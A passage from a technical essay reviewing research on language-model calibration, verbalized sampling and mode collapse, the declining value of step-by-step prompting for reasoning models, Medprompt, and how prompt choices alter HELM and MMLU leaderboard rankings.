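The list matched five runs on calibration with a fraction of the computation, but agreement among runs was better at identifying mistakes. Most of that advantage came from GSM8K, where agreement scored 92.7%. A model can make a different arithmetic error in each run, but it may repeat the same false belief in all of them. That probably also explains why frequency did badly in the study by Tian and colleagues, which tested factual recall.

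Those models are now old. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model whose stated confidence is always 20 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. Overconfidence grew as the task became harder.

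*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. More reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester, though one person is a weak baseline. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98%, while its answers were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

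Developers can also train for calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained this way still made errors, but most of them now came with low confidence.

### Why a plain prompt keeps returning the same answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) used almost the same request for a different purpose, to get more varied output. They ask the model for five responses, each with a numeric probability, and tell it to "sample at random from the full distribution". In a variant, they ask only for unlikely responses, "such that the probability of each response is less than 0.10".

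They were trying to undo mode collapse, the tendency of chat models to give nearly the same response every time. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They fine-tune it on examples of good replies, then usually train it on preference data, in which raters choose the better of two replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They write the reward for a reply y as

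r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the reply's real quality, π_ref(y) is the base model's probability for it, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. The known solution gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward gives

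π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several replies are equally good, their probabilities after training depend only on the base model's probabilities and the power γ. Suppose the base model would tell three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and γ is 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling gives about 92%, 7% and 1%, so the raters' slight preference for familiar text nearly eliminates two of the jokes.

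To check that α is positive, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. Replies that were more probable under a base model tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but we can't get γ from it, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

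The bias is unlikely to be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage of training for one open model, Tulu-70B. With a plain prompt, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples, and then to 10.8% after preference training, so more than half of the original diversity was lost before preference training began. *The One-Word Census* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on examples caused the largest loss in all three model families for which it had the intermediate versions. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, so how much each stage contributes may depend on the model and its training.

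### How the list gets around it

With the jokes above, five plain requests have a 0.92⁵, or 66%, chance of all returning the first joke. A tester could easily conclude that the model can produce only one. If the tester instead asks for three jokes with their probabilities, even the most typical reply is a list of three jokes, although training has narrowed the replies to this request too. If the listed probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a program picks one joke at those rates, the second joke appears 30% of the time instead of 7%.

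In one trial, five plain requests for a joke about cars all returned the same one, about a car that got a flat tire from a fork in the road. The longer prompt produced five different jokes, including one about a Jedi who drives a "Toy-Yoda". The fork joke wasn't among them, so a list of five can omit the answer the model gives most often to a plain request.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution, but the proof assumes that the model writes down roughly the right probabilities. They tested this with the request "Name a US state", using the frequency of state names in a large collection of web pages as a stand-in for the training data. They measured the difference between the model's distribution and these frequencies by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.13 with stated probabilities, 0.44 with a plain list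 in which every state was counted equally, and 14.9 with repeated plain requests.

California gets a high probability in this result because people write about it often, whereas in the prompts that Tian and colleagues used, the probability was the chance that an answer is correct. A doctor who pasted the Verbalized Sampling prompt into a diagnostic question might get the diseases people mention most often, with probabilities that reflect how often people mention them.

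### What the probabilities add to the list

Zhang and colleagues tested poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. Their method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from plain requests, and larger models gained more. A more informative comparison is with a plain list, which asks for several responses but no probabilities. The table's first three rows are human ratings of diversity from 1 to 4, and the last two come from questions with at least 20 right answers each.

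| | Plain request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of the right answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Share of responses that were right | 100% | 96% | 96% |

For jokes and factual lists, asking for a plain list produced over 90% of the gain. The probabilities, or the accompanying instruction to sample at random, mattered more for poems and stories. The human ratings covered only ten topics and one model per task, so the exact shares are uncertain.

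Other results suggest that the numbers themselves have little effect. The team tried seven definitions of the number, including some in which a lower value means a more likely response, and none was clearly best overall. They also had models play people being asked to donate to charity. Choosing at random among the listed replies matched real donations better than choosing by the stated probabilities, although the two versions also differed in how many replies the model listed.

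*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to generate all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones. Also asking for probabilities lowered this to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. On Llama 8B, adding probabilities to the plain request helped slightly. A plain request is therefore a sensible first choice for someone who wants variety.

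The underlying range of answers stays narrow with either kind of list. *The One-Word Census*, which covered 105 models, found that models asked for something unusual tend to give the most typical unusual answer.

### Listing the right answer and knowing it

To test whether variety reduced accuracy, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Every method produced five answers per question. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first answer, or the one with the highest stated probability. Top-k accuracy counts a question as right if any of the k answers is right.

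| Method | Top-1 | Any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, five runs | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Chain of thought, five runs | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| List with probabilities | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| List with probabilities and chain of thought | 34.8% | 48.5% |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities did not visibly reduce accuracy. Accuracy was about two points higher than with the plain request, which is weak evidence of a benefit, and chain of thought helped more.

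A careless comparison would make the list look far better. If an evaluator set its any-of-five score beside the plain request's top-1 score, the apparent gain would be 13.8 points:

44.8 − 31.0 = (43.0 − 31.0) + (44.8 − 43.0) = 12.0 + 1.8

The 12.0 points come from the change in scoring, and only 1.8 come from the prompt.

A correct answer further down a model's list may be there by chance. Suppose a question asks for the year of an event, and the model can only narrow it down to the 1970s. One guess will be right 10% of the time, while a list of five different years will include the right one 50% of the time. In general, if a model can't choose between m candidates, a list of k of them contains the right answer with probability k/m. For example, o3 may have put the Mekong fourth among its guesses for Alexander's river photo only because it was listing large brown rivers.

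Gwern's rule that a success proves knowledge again holds only if luck doesn't explain the success. One check is to shuffle the five answers, show them to the model in a new chat and ask it to pick one. If it picks the right one well over a fifth of the time, it knows something about which answer is right. The evaluator should use every list that contains the right answer, including those where that answer came first.

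Top-k scores are a fair measure when somebody can easily test every candidate. A programmer can run five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests, so the top-5 score measures the model's ability for that use. For someone who asks for a date and can't look it up, the right measure is the top-1 score.

### Do stated probabilities respond properly to evidence?

A set of probabilities also has to be coherent, meaning it must obey the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out a test of three of these rules on ForecastBench questions. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case must add up to 100%. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, and an event can't be less likely than a narrower one that it includes. The model gives the probabilities in separate chats, then all together in one chat, which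 is the easier test.

New evidence adds a further rule. Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 20%, and states that a test is positive in 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem requires

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If the model then states 70%, its numbers contradict each other, whatever the truth about the patient.

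*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely a model's belief updates match those the theorem requires, using internal probabilities instead of stated ones. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the study covered five families of base models, and coherence rose steeply with size (a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count). But the coherence measure is itself a correlation, so a model whose log-odds always moved half as far as they should would still get a perfect score.

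Another test relies on the rule that a coherent forecaster can't expect its own probability to rise. If it states 60% and sees an even chance that the next piece of news will raise that to 80%, the other outcome must lower it to 40%. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which language models broke this rule on simulated data.

These results concern the models' internal predictions, and the calibration studies show that the probabilities models state can follow different patterns. *Hearsay or Fact?* proposes a direct test in which a model states a probability before and after reading one new sentence. The sentences come in pairs, one that strengthens the hypothesis and one that weakens it. An earlier study used only evidence for the correct answer, so a model that raised its confidence after reading anything would have seemed to update correctly.

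*Hearsay or Fact?* also describes LEAP, a system in which the model only judges how likely each piece of evidence would be, and ordinary software uses those judgements to update an explicit prior. This removes arithmetic errors, but it wouldn't prevent the double counting that may have hurt the Bayesian forecasting prompt.

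## Step-by-step prompts for models trained to reason

Reasoning models often propose ideas, test them and drop the failed ones without being asked, so a structured prompt may only tell them to do what they would have done anyway. That would fit o3's results with Piper's photo protocol and Microsoft's panel of doctors, but not GPT-5.5's large gain from the same panel.

### How training produces the steps

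In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe training a base model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. They prompted the model to reason before answering but didn't suggest how to reason.

The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for the right format, whatever its reasoning looked like. The training program then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

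advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. The four correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The program adjusts the model to make the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

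If attempts that recheck a doubtful step are correct more often, training makes rechecking more common, even though no part of the reward is for checking. In one example, a partly trained model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x by repeated squaring when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark such reconsideration. Over the whole training run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

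Training may not have created these habits from nothing. DeepSeek says the base model's training data already contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that had ended up on web pages. The training method needs a reliable automatic check, which is hard to build for a task like writing. A model could therefore be very good at checking its algebra and still need a prompt telling it to consider rival explanations in a field where it had less training.

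### What "think step by step" adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), at the Wharton business school, tested step-by-step prompts in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, the second of their Prompting Science Reports. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three prompts. One told it to think step by step, one told it to answer directly, and one gave neither instruction.

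They reported the average accuracy and also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs, in at least 90% of them, or in a majority. A new prompt can raise the average and still be worse for someone who needs the right answer every time. For example, a model might always get 50 of 100 questions right and get the other 50 right 20% of the time. If a new prompt changes these rates to 96% and 50%, the average rises from 60% to 73%, but the expected number of questions the model gets right in all 25 runs falls from 50 to about 18, because 0.96²⁵ is about 0.36.

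Compared with the direct prompt, step-by-step prompting raised the average accuracy of the non-reasoning models by about 4 to 14 points, though the smallest gain, for GPT-4o mini, was not significant. It also occasionally caused errors on questions that a model otherwise got right. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond.

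The direct prompt puts a non-reasoning model at a disadvantage because it forbids the written working that many such models produce by default. The gains from step-by-step prompting were much smaller against the prompt with neither instruction, which is the relevant comparison for most users.

The group's companion reports tested two other popular tricks. Telling a model that it was an expert generally didn't improve its accuracy on difficult factual questions, while telling it that it was a toddler often lowered it. Offering a tip or making a threat had no reliable overall effect, though it sometimes greatly raised or lowered performance on single questions.

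*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) notes that other research on personas has found mixed results. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), personas affected reasoning benchmark scores most in models with 7 billion parameters, and the effect was close to noise at 14 billion. But personas affected how well models followed instructions at all sizes.

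### Medprompt and the model that overtook it

Before reasoning models, elaborate prompting could produce large gains. The best-known example is Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) built for GPT-4 and described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They tested it mainly on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

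Medprompt first has GPT-4 answer a set of training questions with a chain of thought. If an answer is wrong, the software discards the question, on the assumption that the reasoning is unreliable. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer. Shuffling the options keeps a preference for one position, such as option A, from determining the result.

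GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA this way, compared with 81.4% with five fixed examples. Chains of thought added 3.4 points, and the examples and the vote added 2.2 each, though these gains depend on the order in which the team added the parts. Without the vote, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own chains of thought, compared with 83.8% with ones written by medical experts.

Medprompt's gain did not come from tuning the method to the test questions. The team had set aside 20% of each benchmark until the end, and Medprompt did slightly better on those questions than on the rest. It also beat a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points on exams in other subjects, such as law and accounting.

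OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave the model the same medical tests with a plain prompt.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Clinical knowledge (MMLU) | 95.8% | 93.6% |

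The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorisation can't explain that score. Medprompt still led on clinical knowledge. It also remained useful on a smaller budget, reaching about 92% on MedQA with GPT-4o for roughly $50, while the best result with o1-preview cost around $500.

Nori and colleagues then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples were neutral or harmful on average across all the tests. The examples contained only questions and answers, so examples that include reasoning might still help. Voting across runs with shuffled answer options, which adds computation without telling the model how to think, helped on every test.

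A prompt that described the exam in more detail helped slightly. It also told the model to "Think deeply and thoroughly", so the gain could have come from either the description or the instruction.

There is some evidence that instructions to reason still worked. When a prompt told o1-preview to take as much time as it needed, the model used more reasoning tokens and was more accurate than when another prompt told it that an emergency required a quick answer. But the comparison had no neutral prompt, so part of the difference may be because the request to hurry made the model perform worse.

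### When examples get in the way

DeepSeek also found that examples consistently lowered the scores of its reasoning model, and it advises users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at this effect in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, using GSM8K, the math benchmark on which worked examples had once helped so much. The table gives the best score with 1 to 16 worked examples from the dataset, followed by the scores for two prompts without examples.

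| Model | Worked examples | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, already writes out its working. Worked examples lowered its score by almost ten points, but raised the score of Llama, a general model that often states an answer first, by 13. The style of the examples seems to matter more than their number. When Mathstral wrote the examples itself, it scored 83.6%, almost the same as with the problem alone. Pushkin and colleagues argue that human-written examples distract a capable model by making it imitate their style and format while it works on the problem.

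Kojima's sentence still helped all three models, though Mathstral and Qwen gained only 2.3 points. Because these are small models from 2024, the table is better evidence about why a prompt's value declines than about how much value remains today.

The study also shows how a score can measure the wrong thing. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. The model could solve the problems but hadn't picked up the format from one example. Adding a sentence about the format raised the first score to 83.3%.

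### Asking coding agents to think harder

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran a preregistered test on more recent models. They gave 24 programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open-weight reasoning models, and varied the instructions without changing the task. They used hidden tests to check whether each solution worked. The main study included 4,644 valid runs.

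One prompt asked for several approaches, a comparison of their trade-offs and an implementation of the best, much like the propose-evaluate-select prompt that did badly in forecasting. This prompt multiplied the open models' reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, and the overall success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the baseline. Results differed in 39 matched comparisons, and the baseline did better in 26 of them. If neither prompt were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 5% of the time, so the results weakly suggest that the prompt hurt performance and show no sign that it helped.

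The baseline left little room for improvement, so the harder tasks are more informative. On hard combinations of task and model, asking for several approaches added 0.4 points when the researchers used separate runs to choose the combinations and to measure the effect. Using the same runs for both had given a gain of 4.8 points, which was too high because some combinations had been classed as hard partly through bad luck.

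They also had a model classify the steps in 2,801 reasoning records without being told which prompt had produced each record. Asking for several approaches typically added three and a half candidate strategies, and the agent developed about three of these before dropping them. None of the dropped strategies contained a solution that a baseline run had looked for and missed.

"Think deeply" prompts increased reasoning by 1.6 to 2.2 times, but the typical run contained no more hypotheses, evidence or checks than before. Demands for certainty made the agents recheck what they had already settled. In the worst case, an agent reran a set of tests six times after all of them had passed.

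Prompt length wasn't the cause, since repeating the full task description added almost no cost. In a separate set of harder software repairs, the extra reasoning from a higher effort setting improved success for some models but only added cost for others.

The study is limited because few of its tasks required a choice between different designs, which is where comparing approaches should help most. Its main prompts also differed from the baseline by only about a clause, and it didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show what a thousand-word protocol would do for the strongest models. Small gains still appear elsewhere, for example when o3-mini answered leaderboard questions with structured prompts, and the effect of built-in reasoning also varies with the wording of the question.

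### What developers now recommend

Developers' guides have changed in the same direction. In its earlier advice on extended thinking, a setting that lets Claude reason before it answers, Anthropic told users to start with general instructions and add step-by-step ones only to fix problems. It recommended traditional chain-of-thought prompting for use with thinking turned off. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the model as able to "reason through ambiguous tasks with less direction".

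OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains many sample prompts, some of them long, but none lays out a method of reasoning. Users control the amount of reasoning with a separate effort setting. The prompts specify when the model may act without permission, whose instructions take priority, how to write, and when to hand work to other agents. One limits repeat tests to cases where new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify them. Weinberger and Hozez found the kind of repetition this prompt discourages to be expensive and useless.

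OpenAI also warns that Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions it finds in files, and that unclear or conflicting ones may make it stop work early. So a long prompt that has accumulated advice over several years could do more harm now than when it was written.

These guides are evidence of what developers have noticed, but they don't include the comparisons behind their advice. OpenAI tells users to evaluate the sample prompts on their own model and tasks. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still covers the use of examples in prompts for its current models.

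### Information that reasoning can't supply

The recommended prompts mostly contain things a model can't work out by thinking, such as the user's goal, the format, the rules of the field and the limits of the tools. Suppose a model has to sort invoices, and one is dated 03/04/2026. This means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. If nothing else in the task shows which convention applies, the model has to guess, however carefully it reasons. Adding "Dates are in British format" solves the problem, and a better model needs that information just as much. Microsoft's plain diagnostic prompt had a similar gap, because it didn't mention cost.

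An evaluator can separate the information in a long prompt from its instructions about how to think by testing four versions. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Without the steps | With the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the facts | 60% | 61% |
| With the facts | 72% | 73% |

The full prompt gains 13 points over the plain one, and the other two versions show that 12 of them come from the facts, which would fit in a much shorter prompt. Someone who compared only the plain and full prompts would credit the long prompt with the whole gain.

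Some instructions belong to both categories, because they tell the model to gather information. Weinberger and Hozez tested a prompt that told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. It did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous one, agents given the prompt failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, against none of five for the baseline, because they hadn't read a requirements file in the project. Five runs each is a tiny sample, but the unread file gives a clear reason for the failures. Weinberger and Hozez recommend keeping an explicit instruction to inspect the project whenever the specification is ambiguous.

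Extra information can also hurt if it is wrong. When the prompt contained a misleading hint about how the code was organised, the agents did about four times as much reasoning before their first edit and made more assumptions that the code didn't support.

Even correct information in a prompt becomes less useful as models get better at finding it themselves. The baseline agents passed that ambiguous task without anyone telling them what was in the requirements file. The prompt still has to include user preferences and rules that nobody has written down.

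## Re-running a leaderboard with structured prompts

Google's announcement of its Gemini Ultra model on 6 December 2023 is a simple case of unequal prompting. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called the model the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google compared its score of 90.0% with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The two models had taken the exam in different ways. GPT-4's prompt contained five solved questions before the new one. Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for every question. If enough of them agreed, the software took the majority answer; otherwise, it used the answer that the model gave without reasoning. Google had devised this method, which it calls uncertainty routing, and tuned the required level of agreement for each model on separate validation questions.

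The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, contains the figures for a like-for-like comparison:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved questions in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| One answer without reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra trailed by 2.7 points in the first row and gained 6.3 points from the new method, which gives the announced lead of 3.6 points. Google also tried the method on GPT-4, so the last row is a fair test. But it is the only row in which Gemini Ultra leads or passes the human experts' 89.8%.

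Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, objected that this was "not a controlled comparison". They gave the exam to 25 models with the same five examples per subject, and GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's own figure. That difference is larger than the gap between the two models in the first row. They couldn't keep the prompt identical for every model, because Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences when the scoring program needed a letter, so they added an instruction for it to answer with one letter.

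### A second look at HELM

Their leaderboard is part of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source system that runs models from many companies on standardised datasets and lets anyone inspect the prompts and responses. In *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (November 2025) tested whether HELM's rankings would stay the same with better prompts. Mai and Liang were among the co-authors.

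The first version of the study covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 Mini. A revision extended it to six models. The overall results below come from the revision, and the scores on individual benchmarks come from the first version.

Three of the seven benchmarks, GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are general. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question and the trivial items removed. The other four benchmarks are medical. In MedCalc-Bench the model does calculations from patient notes, and in Medec it judges whether a note contains an error. HeadQA and MedBullets consist of exam questions.

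The team generated its prompts with DSPy, a framework in which a developer declares the inputs and outputs of a task and software assembles the prompt. DSPy can also run a prompt optimizer. Each model took each benchmark with five prompts:

| Prompt | What it contains | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | HELM's instruction, with no request for reasoning | – |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in DSPy's template of labelled fields | 138 |
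| Zero-Shot CoT | The template with a field for reasoning before the answer | 164 |
| BFRS | The reasoning template and up to three worked examples | 1,779 |
| MIPROv2 | The reasoning template, a rewritten instruction and up to three worked examples | 1,694 |

The optimizers used 90% of each benchmark's training questions to collect worked examples and the other 10% to compare prompts. They did not use the test questions. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at every step, and answered each question once per prompt. HELM scored all the answers the same way.

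### How the two optimizers find a prompt

BFRS stands for Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search. Much like Medprompt, it first has the model answer training questions and saves the successful answers, with their reasoning, as possible examples.

The program then draws a few examples at random, adds them to the prompt and scores the prompt on a batch of validation questions. It repeats this many times, without changing the instruction, and returns the set of examples with the highest score. With 40 saved examples there are 9,880 possible sets of three, so the search tries only a small fraction of them.

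MIPROv2 saves examples in the same way but also searches for a better instruction. A language model, the proposer, receives a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results of earlier trials, and writes several candidate instructions. MIPROv2 then searches for a good pairing of an instruction with a set of examples.

It chooses what to try next by comparing its best trials so far with the rest. Let ℓ(v) be how common a configuration v is among the best trials, and g(v) how common it is among the others. The program picks the candidate with the highest ratio

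ℓ(v) / g(v)

Suppose one instruction appeared in four of the five best trials and in three of the other fifteen. Its ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the program will probably try it again with different examples. To save money, the program scores most trials on small batches of validation questions. It periodically scores the leading candidates on the whole validation set, and at the end it returns the one with the highest score on that set.

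MIPROv2 can produce odd instructions. For the medical calculations, it produced one about a busy emergency room that included the line "The patient's life may depend on your accuracy." On that benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.7% with MIPROv2's prompt and 35.3% with the plain request for reasoning.

### Chain of thought did nearly all the work

In the revision, models gained an average of 6 percentage points over HELM's baseline when each used its best prompt, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Adding chain of thought raised the mean score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The optimizers raised it only to 66.3%, although their prompts were roughly ten times as long as the extra text in the simple template.

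MMLU-Pro shows how this can reorder two models:

| Prompt on MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 76.3% | 77.1% | −0.8 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 77.7% | 78.4% | −0.7 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 79.7% | 76.2% | +3.5 |
| BFRS | 80.1% | 76.5% | +3.6 |
| MIPROv2 | 80.6% | 76.1% | +4.5 |
| Best prompt for each | 80.6% | 78.4% | +2.2 |

o3 Mini leads with the two prompts that don't ask for reasoning, and Claude leads with the three that do. This makes sense, because o3 Mini is a reasoning model and the study ran Claude as a non-reasoning one. HELM's baseline used the same words for both models but in effect let only one of them think. The same thing happened on the medical calculations, where Claude rose from 21.0% to 35.3% with chain of thought and caught up with o3 Mini, which barely moved.

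Aali and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the optimizers added so little. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the most likely wrong answer 20%. A new prompt can reverse their order only if it shifts at least 25 points of probability, enough to bring both to 45%. They prove that a new prompt can't change the distribution of answers by more than it changes the distribution of chains of thought. They then argue that reasoning widens the top answer's lead because many different chains arrive at it, so a small change in the chains rarely changes which answer comes out on top.

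The first part is sound, but the second is an assumption, since they didn't measure these leads. It also fits their experiment poorly, because a single run at temperature 0 follows one chain and doesn't average over many. The best evidence that the optimizers added little is that the scores stayed flat.

o3 Mini was not insensitive to every change, either. On GPQA it scored 57.6% with HELM's baseline and 66.6% with Zero-Shot Predict, which has the same instruction in a different template and no extra request to reason. A gain of nine points from labelled fields suggests that the old format was costing it marks. On GSM8K the same change of template lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash from 84.0% to 77.3%. Such shifts nearly cancel in the average, which rose by only 0.3 points in the first version, but they can easily alter a ranking.

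### Which rank changes are real

The first version reports a 95% confidence interval for every score, so we can check its three rank changes. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, the differences are:

| Benchmark | Comparison | With HELM's baseline | With the best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude minus o3 Mini | −0.8 ± 4.1 | +2.2 ± 4.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o minus Gemini | −2.9 ± 3.4 | +6.5 ± 2.9 |
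| MedCalc-Bench | Claude minus o3 Mini | −13.0 ± 3.9 | +0.6 ± 4.2 |

Neither MMLU-Pro difference is distinguishable from zero. On GSM8K, GPT-4o clearly leads with the best prompts, but Gemini's earlier lead may have been luck. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini clearly leads at first and the two models then tie. So changing the prompts doesn't turn a clear lead for one model into a clear lead for the other on any of the three benchmarks.

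The changes in the gaps are better established. GPT-4o gained 9.4 points relative to Gemini on GSM8K (±4.5), and Claude gained 13.6 points relative to o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench (±5.8). The baseline scores were a good reason to reject Claude for medical calculations, but they no longer are once the prompt asks for reasoning.

Comparing more models makes rank changes more likely, so the increase from three benchmarks with rank changes to five in the revision is also less striking. Four models form six pairs and six models form fifteen, which leaves more close pairs that a small shift in scores can reverse.

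These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Aali and colleagues ran each search once, and a different random seed might have produced a better or worse prompt.

### Picking the winner after the race

The optimizers chose their prompts without seeing the test questions, but the study then picked the best of the five prompts by its test score, which favours lucky scores. If five prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error, the highest of the five will be 1.16 standard errors too high on average.

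GPQA has 446 questions here. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 446) = 2.3 points

so the best score would be inflated by about 2.7 points.

The real inflation is smaller, because all five prompts face the same questions. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, it falls to

1.16 × 2.3 × √(1 − ρ)

which is about 1.3 points for ρ = 0.75. The published scores don't include the question-by-question results that one would need to estimate ρ.

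o3 Mini's GPQA results look like an example. Leaving out the baseline, its four scores were 66.6%, 66.4%, 65.5% and 68.4%. Their average is 66.7%, and the best of four equally good prompts with independent errors would score about 69% by luck. Aali and colleagues note that o3 Mini's lead over Claude on GPQA widened from 0.6 to 4.3 points with the best prompts. Part of the 4.3 may come from this selection, and most of o3 Mini's own improvement came from the template.

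Selection can't explain the overall gain, though. In the first version, the three prompts that asked for reasoning beat the baseline by an average of 4.0 points, and choosing the best prompt for each model raised the gain only to 4.2. Errors on the seven benchmarks partly cancel in an average, so choosing the best score benefits less from luck. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that HELM's no-reasoning baseline underestimates models than it does about which model should rank first on a given benchmark.

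An evaluator can remove the bias with little extra effort by choosing each model's prompt based on validation scores and then running only that prompt on the test questions.

### A low baseline and a low ceiling

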